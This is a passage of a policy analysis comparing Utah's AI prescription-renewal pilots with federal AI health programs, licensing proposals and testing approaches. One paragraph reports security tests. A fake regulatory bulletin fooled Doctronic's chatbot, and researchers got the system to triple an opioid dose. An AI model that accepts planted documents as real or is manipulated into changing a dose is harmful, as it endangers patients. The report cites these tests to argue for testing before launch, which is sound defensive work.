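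Utah also signed contracts with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). They seem to have a different role from the five companies, because the state's AI office names neither organization in its answers about the prescription renewal pilots or the pilots that start treatment.

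Unlike the start-ups, health systems hold patients' laboratory results and visit notes, and can see whether a patient later comes to the emergency room. If either system tested a renewal tool within its own records, it could measure how often this information changes the renewal decision, which Doctronic's results cannot show.

The table compares the four agreements that involve prescriptions:

| | Doctronic | Legion | August AI | Nolla |
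|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Renew routine prescriptions | Diagnose acne and start topical drugs |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injectables | Unstable patients, drugs that need new tests | Controlled substances | Minors, pregnancy, severe acne, oral drugs |
| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | Every renewal in phase one | 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
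| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | Set in its agreement | At least 95% |
| Initial term | Ended October 2026 | Ends about March 2027 | Up to 12 months | Ends October 5, 2027 |

### Does one permission lead to the next?

In June 2026, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep". She told Marketplace that people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more AI in health care than they first envisioned.

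In January, Quarles told clients that Utah's permission covered only prescription renewals. By October, the state allowed an AI to diagnose a condition and choose the first drug.

The companies want to expand the care they offer. Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Nolla is exploring birth control. Fadul hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and flu.

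The order of events also supports Mello. Utah approved first prescriptions without waiting for Doctronic's pilot to show that AI could renew prescriptions safely on its own. At the time, Doctronic was not known to have completed phase one with any group of drugs, and no one had published an independent evaluation of the pilot. In the state's defense, even excellent results from Doctronic would reveal little about whether another company's AI can recognize acne.

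None of the existing pilots is known to have gained new powers. Two drugs were removed from Doctronic's formulary, and Legion's is much narrower. Each new company had to submit its own proposal, and the state publishes the signed agreements, so the medical board and legislators can object to each one.

The safeguards have also become stricter. Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours, and the AI then loses its autonomy until the state is satisfied. New applicants will need a technical and clinical review by an outside evaluator, which partly answers Mello's complaint in March that no independent evaluation was planned.

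Mello's warning is right about the pace, but Utah has expanded through separate public decisions rather than by gradually loosening a single one. The greater danger may be that the state takes on more pilots than it can supervise. In June it had about 40 new proposals to assess, and by October it had five companies to oversee in these clinical pilots. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the renewal program. Outside evaluators and the medical board's working group can help, but someone still has to read every monthly report and spot numbers that look wrong.

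### Testing programs in other states

Doctronic hopes for nationwide approval, but Utah's permission applies only within the state. Legion's agreement requires patients to be in Utah when they use the service, so it would not cover a Salt Lake City resident who runs out of tablets while working in Idaho. To serve the whole country, a company would need permission from many states or a change in federal law.

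Texas, Arizona and Delaware created regulatory sandboxes, which give temporary permission for tests, before the 2026 legislative sessions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Texas's AI program took effect in January 2026 and allows tests of up to 36 months, the same as Utah's maximum when two extensions are included.

Even with a sandbox, a state must approve a particular company and decide which agency will supervise it before an AI can renew prescriptions. In a later newsletter, Hooper Lundy described oversight of clinical AI as unsettled in all three states and suggested that the conflict between Utah's medical board and its AI office could recur there. Those states could avoid some of that conflict by consulting their medical boards before a pilot starts.

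In January 2026, BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions* reported that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming were exploring a similar approach. By June, Doctronic was in talks to move into Arizona and Wyoming, according to Marketplace.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of up to ten years from federal regulations, which states cannot waive. It could in principle address the problem Gerke raises, but it is still a bill, so no company can rely on it.

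### Licensing AI instead of waiving the rules

The Cicero Institute's model bill would give states a more permanent solution by licensing AI as a provider of care. Bills in Iowa and Idaho have also proposed licensing AI medical services.

A company might prefer a license to one of Utah's contracts because it is hard to hire physicians, sign up pharmacies and persuade insurers to pay when an agreement lasts 12 months and the state can end it at any time. A license would also give every company the same published standard, whereas Utah negotiates with each company separately and now has three different thresholds for agreement with physicians.

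A license created by statute could also meet the state requirement in the Healthy Technology Act, the federal bill on AI prescribers, but not the FDA requirement.

The difficulty is deciding what an AI must do to earn the license. Utah's pilots have not yet produced enough evidence to set a good standard, and a poor one would do more damage in a permanent law than in a one-year contract. A pharmacist interviewed by Drug Topics (2026) expects Utah's regulators to need licensing rules eventually. It would make sense to write them after the pilots' results are available.

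### States that reserve titles or decisions for people

Other states have moved in the opposite direction, with two kinds of law. The first restricts the titles and terms AI products may use. Oregon, for example, bans nonhumans from using nurses' titles. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using terms that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care. Such laws would do little to stop a service like Doctronic, which tells patients at the start that they are dealing with AI.

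The second kind restricts what an AI may do. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Earlier that year, Nevada had passed a law prohibiting anyone from offering AI as a provider of mental or behavioral health care.

These two laws mainly concern therapy chatbots, and it is unclear how they would apply to a service that renews antidepressants. Legion's AI asks about mood and suicidal thoughts, but only to decide whether to renew a prescription. In Illinois or Nevada, the company would have to show that this is not therapy, and would then face the same licensing question that Utah settled by contract.

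## How the Utah pilot and the federal programs connect

The federal programs are part of a shared policy, but Utah's pilot does not seem to be. CMS and the FDA designed ACCESS and TEMPO together, and ARPA-H launched ADVOCATE partly to advance the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. No known public record shows that a federal agency funded, approved or supervised the Doctronic pilot.

| Measure | Documented link | Inference only |
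|---|---|---|
| ACCESS and TEMPO | The rules of each program refer to the other | None needed |
| ADVOCATE | ARPA-H intends it to advance the Action Plan | That Medicare will later pay for its agents through ACCESS |
| January guidance | Makary presented it as AI policy | That the FDA timed it to help companies in ACCESS |
| Utah's pilot | None found | That federal officials left it alone because they approve of it |

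### The AI Action Plan

The plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, covers the whole economy, but two of its recommendations bear directly on health care. The first is to set up regulatory sandboxes, or "AI Centers of Excellence", where researchers and companies could test AI tools quickly with the help of agencies such as the FDA. Akin's *Another Piece in the AI Policy Puzzle* explains that they would share their data and results openly in return. The second is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to bring together companies, researchers and officials to develop national standards for AI in health care and other fields.

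In its AI Action Plan, the White House said organizations were adopting AI too slowly and called for a "try-first" approach, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*. It also proposed withholding some federal money from states with restrictive AI rules. MedCity News (2025) reported that leaders in health care AI welcomed the plan but noted that it left out AI safety, patient consent and the role of key health regulators. The disputes over Doctronic have largely been about safety and the role of regulators.

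TEMPO is the federal program most like the plan's sandboxes. McDermott+'s *ACCESS + TEMPO* reports that the FDA's chief of staff, Jim Traficant, called it a "regulatory sandbox". But TEMPO companies report their data to the FDA, which is a narrower commitment than sharing it openly.

### The health department's strategy and request for comment

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, the FDA and ARPA-H, released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* on December 4, 2025. The strategy is mostly about how the department uses AI in its own work. It reports 271 active or planned uses in fiscal year 2024 and projects about 70% more in 2025.

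One of the strategy's five parts, on patient care, lists heart disease and diabetes among its possible priorities and includes investment in "technology-enabled care and AI" to improve health and control costs. HHS also writes that AI "will augment clinicians" and support human decisions.

On the day he issued the department's AI strategy, Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill promoted ACCESS at a joint event with CMS head Mehmet Oz and FDA leaders, according to CMS's *Readout* (2025). The event shows that the department's leaders backed both ACCESS and the AI strategy, though it proves little about who designed either.

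On December 23, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The request, which appears in the Federal Register (2025), names three tools: regulation, reimbursement, and research and development. The federal measures fit these categories neatly:

- **Regulation:** the FDA's January guidance and TEMPO
- **Reimbursement:** ACCESS
- **Research and development:** ADVOCATE

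The department also criticized traditional Medicare payment much as CMS did when it justified ACCESS. The department wrote that coverage decisions are slow and that paying for new technology rarely reduces net spending.

However, the request cannot have produced these measures, because HHS had begun to carry out the policy before the comment period ended. CMS had already announced ACCESS, and the FDA and ARPA-H acted in January, several weeks before the February 23 deadline.

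Two of the request's ten questions concern AI that is not a medical device. HHS asked how to evaluate such products, what legal problems they raise, such as liability and privacy, and "what role, if any" the department should play. Doctronic describes its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, so by the company's account these questions apply to its product. HHS asked them in the same month that Doctronic's service went live.

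### What followed in 2026

HHS received 7,330 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025). Officials discussed them at a public event on June 25, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Commenters had asked for better coordination within the department, help putting AI into practice, and ways to measure how good clinical AI tools are. Arman Sharma, an HHS official, admitted that too often in government "the right hand doesn't talk to the left hand".

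The event also showed that agencies within HHS have different ideas about human control. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, said that its agent would take the action a patient needs instead of directing her to a clinician. Kelly Cronin of the Administration for Community Living, which supports older and disabled people, described a competition for AI tools that help caregivers, which her agency judges partly on "human in-the-loop accountability". Different rules may make sense for these different tasks, but the department has a shared policy of getting more AI into care and has not settled how much the AI should do alone.

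Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, said at the event that the FDA would work on coordination, including "between federal and state oversight bodies". No speaker mentioned Utah.

In July, more than fifty leaders from government, business and health care met at a U.S. Chamber of Commerce roundtable. Officials from HHS, the FDA and CMS took part, and the discussion again pointed to a need for clearer rules and closer coordination between government and industry. The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI in August. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject over the coming year. Until then, federal agencies have several programs for clinical AI but no common standard for AI that treats patients.

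Newer federal documents may refer to AI as "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to use that term. The order did not change the legal definition of AI.

### Did the federal government play any part in Utah?

Utah set up its system of regulatory agreements more than a year before the White House released the Action Plan, and Doctronic proposed the pilot. Utah and Doctronic signed their contract three months after the plan's release, so the plan may have encouraged them, but there is no evidence that it did. The contract refers to federal requirements only in routine ways.

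The FDA has not intervened in the pilot, and a summary of Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to. This does not mean that the agency helped design the pilot.

Utah has, however, suggested a future federal role. In slides for the June meeting with the medical board, the state sketched a way to license AI much as states license physicians. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and DOPL would handle enforcement.

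Two months later, the FDA said it was considering a "competency-based approach" similar to the way doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The two ideas are very similar, but this does not show that Utah and the FDA worked together. Bressman and colleagues had already proposed licensing AI in 2025, so both may have drawn on the same debate.

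### One product and five measures

Suppose a company has built an AI that adjusts blood pressure drugs for Medicare patients. One of them is a 70-year-old woman in Salt Lake City who takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day. Her readings at home average 150, and the AI concludes that she should take 20 milligrams. None of the measures gives the company everything it needs:

| Measure | What it could supply | What would still be missing |
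|---|---|---|
| An agreement with Utah | State permission for the AI to change doses in Utah | FDA authorization, payment, permission in other states |
| The January guidance | Freedom from device rules if the AI only advises a clinician | Any relief for an AI that acts alone |
| TEMPO | Temporary relief from device rules | State permission, payment, lasting authorization |
| ACCESS | Up to $360 per patient in the first year | State permission, relief from device rules |
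| ADVOCATE | Research money, trials, early advice from the FDA | FDA authorization itself, state permission, Medicare payment |

What the company should do depends mainly on whether a clinician approves each change.

If a clinician approves the prescriptions, Doctronic could enroll in Medicare, set up an affiliated medical practice that enrolls, or supply its software to an organization already enrolled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises digital health companies to do one of these because CMS does not pay vendors just for appearing in its directory.

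The company might then avoid device rules under the January guidance. But daily readings from a home cuff might count as a pattern, which exempt software is not allowed to analyze. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not made clear where the line is. Winning one of the few places in TEMPO would remove this uncertainty for a while.

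A nurse practitioner or physician could then approve the new dose, and Medicare would pay in full if enough of the company's patients reached their targets. The company would not need an agreement with Utah, because a licensed person would write the prescription.

If the AI changed doses itself, Doctronic would have to negotiate a new agreement, since the current one covers only renewals at the same dose. TEMPO would also be a poor fit because the FDA requires clinician supervision and excludes devices with a potential for serious risk. Too high a dose of a blood pressure drug can make an older patient faint and break a hip. The company would probably need ordinary FDA authorization before the AI could change doses.

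ADVOCATE is meant to produce this kind of authorization, and its agents may adjust drugs for high blood pressure. But ARPA-H has already chosen its three patient-facing teams, so our company would have to pay for its own studies.

An AI might be able to adjust doses without Utah's permission if a doctor set the limits in advance. Some insulin pumps already adjust doses automatically within limits set by a clinician. Similarly, a doctor could prescribe 10-milligram lisinopril tablets and let the AI choose between one and two a day. The doctor would then arguably have prescribed both doses. This would work only within a narrow range, and a state board might still object if the AI used clinical judgment to choose.

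The federal measures therefore fit together fairly well for an AI that a clinician supervises, and that product does not need Utah's help. An autonomous AI needs that help but has no quick federal route to go with it. Officials would probably not have left this gap if they had designed all five measures as one path to autonomous prescribing.

### Testing during use or before it

The measures also differ in when a company has to prove that its product works. Utah and TEMPO let patients use a product while the company gathers most of the evidence. In ADVOCATE, tests on simulated patients, an FDA application and randomized trials come before wide use.

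According to *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the main case for early use is the "chicken-and-egg" problem behind TEMPO. Companies need patient data to win authorization, but doctors and insurers hesitate to use an unauthorized product. Abramson also said at the June event that clinical AI tools often behave very differently once they are on the market. A product that arrives in three years also doesn't help patients control their high blood pressure now.

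Early use works only if somebody notices the harm and can stop it, but a pilot small enough to limit harm can easily be too small to reveal it. Suppose our blood pressure AI seriously injures 0.3% of patients a year. A pilot with 500 patients would have about a one in five chance of no such injuries in its first year, and the AI would then look safe. If the company expanded to 10,000 patients, about 30 a year would be injured.

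The lack of a control group makes this problem worse. Older people who take blood pressure drugs sometimes faint anyway, so a company that sees three fainting cases among 500 patients cannot tell whether its AI caused any of them. A randomized trial can compare that number with the number among similar patients who receive ordinary care.

Testers can find some weaknesses without involving patients. In January, the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's chatbot a fake regulatory bulletin, and the chatbot treated it as real, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). Security researchers also got the system to triple a patient's opioid dose, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The Utah pilot excludes opioids and does not let the AI change doses, so this should not have led to a dangerous renewal. But the state could have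 required Doctronic to pass such tests before launch.

Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Perrone that companies may gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence", but risk losing public trust and provoking a backlash. A backlash would also hurt companies that had tested their products properly.

ADVOCATE's order of steps protects patients better, and its trials should show whether the agent improves their health. But the program is due to last more than three years, and developers may replace the underlying AI models several times before it ends. The trials could then provide excellent evidence about an outdated version. The FDA can approve some future changes in advance, but a completely new model may behave too differently for the old results to apply.

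The FDA's August paper combines the two approaches. Under its proposal, a device would have to pass benchmark tests and a clinical check before reaching patients, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency does not address whether current law allows the proposal, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. This is a problem for any plan that accepts weaker evidence at the start, because such a plan depends on the FDA being able to act later.

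Testing first seems clearly better for autonomous dose changes, since a mistake can injure someone within days and researchers can learn a lot from old records and simulated patients. A three-year program would be excessive for an app that reminds people to take their tablets. Renewals fall in between, and whether testing should come first depends on the drug. Testing first is right for apixaban but hardly necessary for loratadine.

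### Do analysts see one policy?

ArentFox Schiff describes ACCESS and TEMPO as a "coordinated step" by federal regulators. National Law Review connects the January guidance to the administration's wider push for deregulation and AI, but notes that the remaining limits may disappoint developers. Neither analysis treats Utah's pilot as part of the federal effort.

Accounts that start from the Utah pilot don't fit the idea of a single national plan. PYMNTS presents states as moving ahead while the FDA steps back, and The Next Web argues that the FDA should be setting the rules instead of a state commerce department. Perrone expects Doctronic and similar companies to expand across states with different regulatory approaches.

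The evidence supports the first group on payment and devices, and the second on prescribing. Warraich's account of ADVOCATE also suggests federal coordination is fairly loose. "I don't make regulatory policy," he told Fierce Healthcare, and he does not design payment models either. He hopes that building the technology will force other agencies to decide how to regulate and pay for it.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff sees a coordinated policy, but it advises companies interested in TEMPO to keep pursuing ordinary FDA authorization in case they are not selected.
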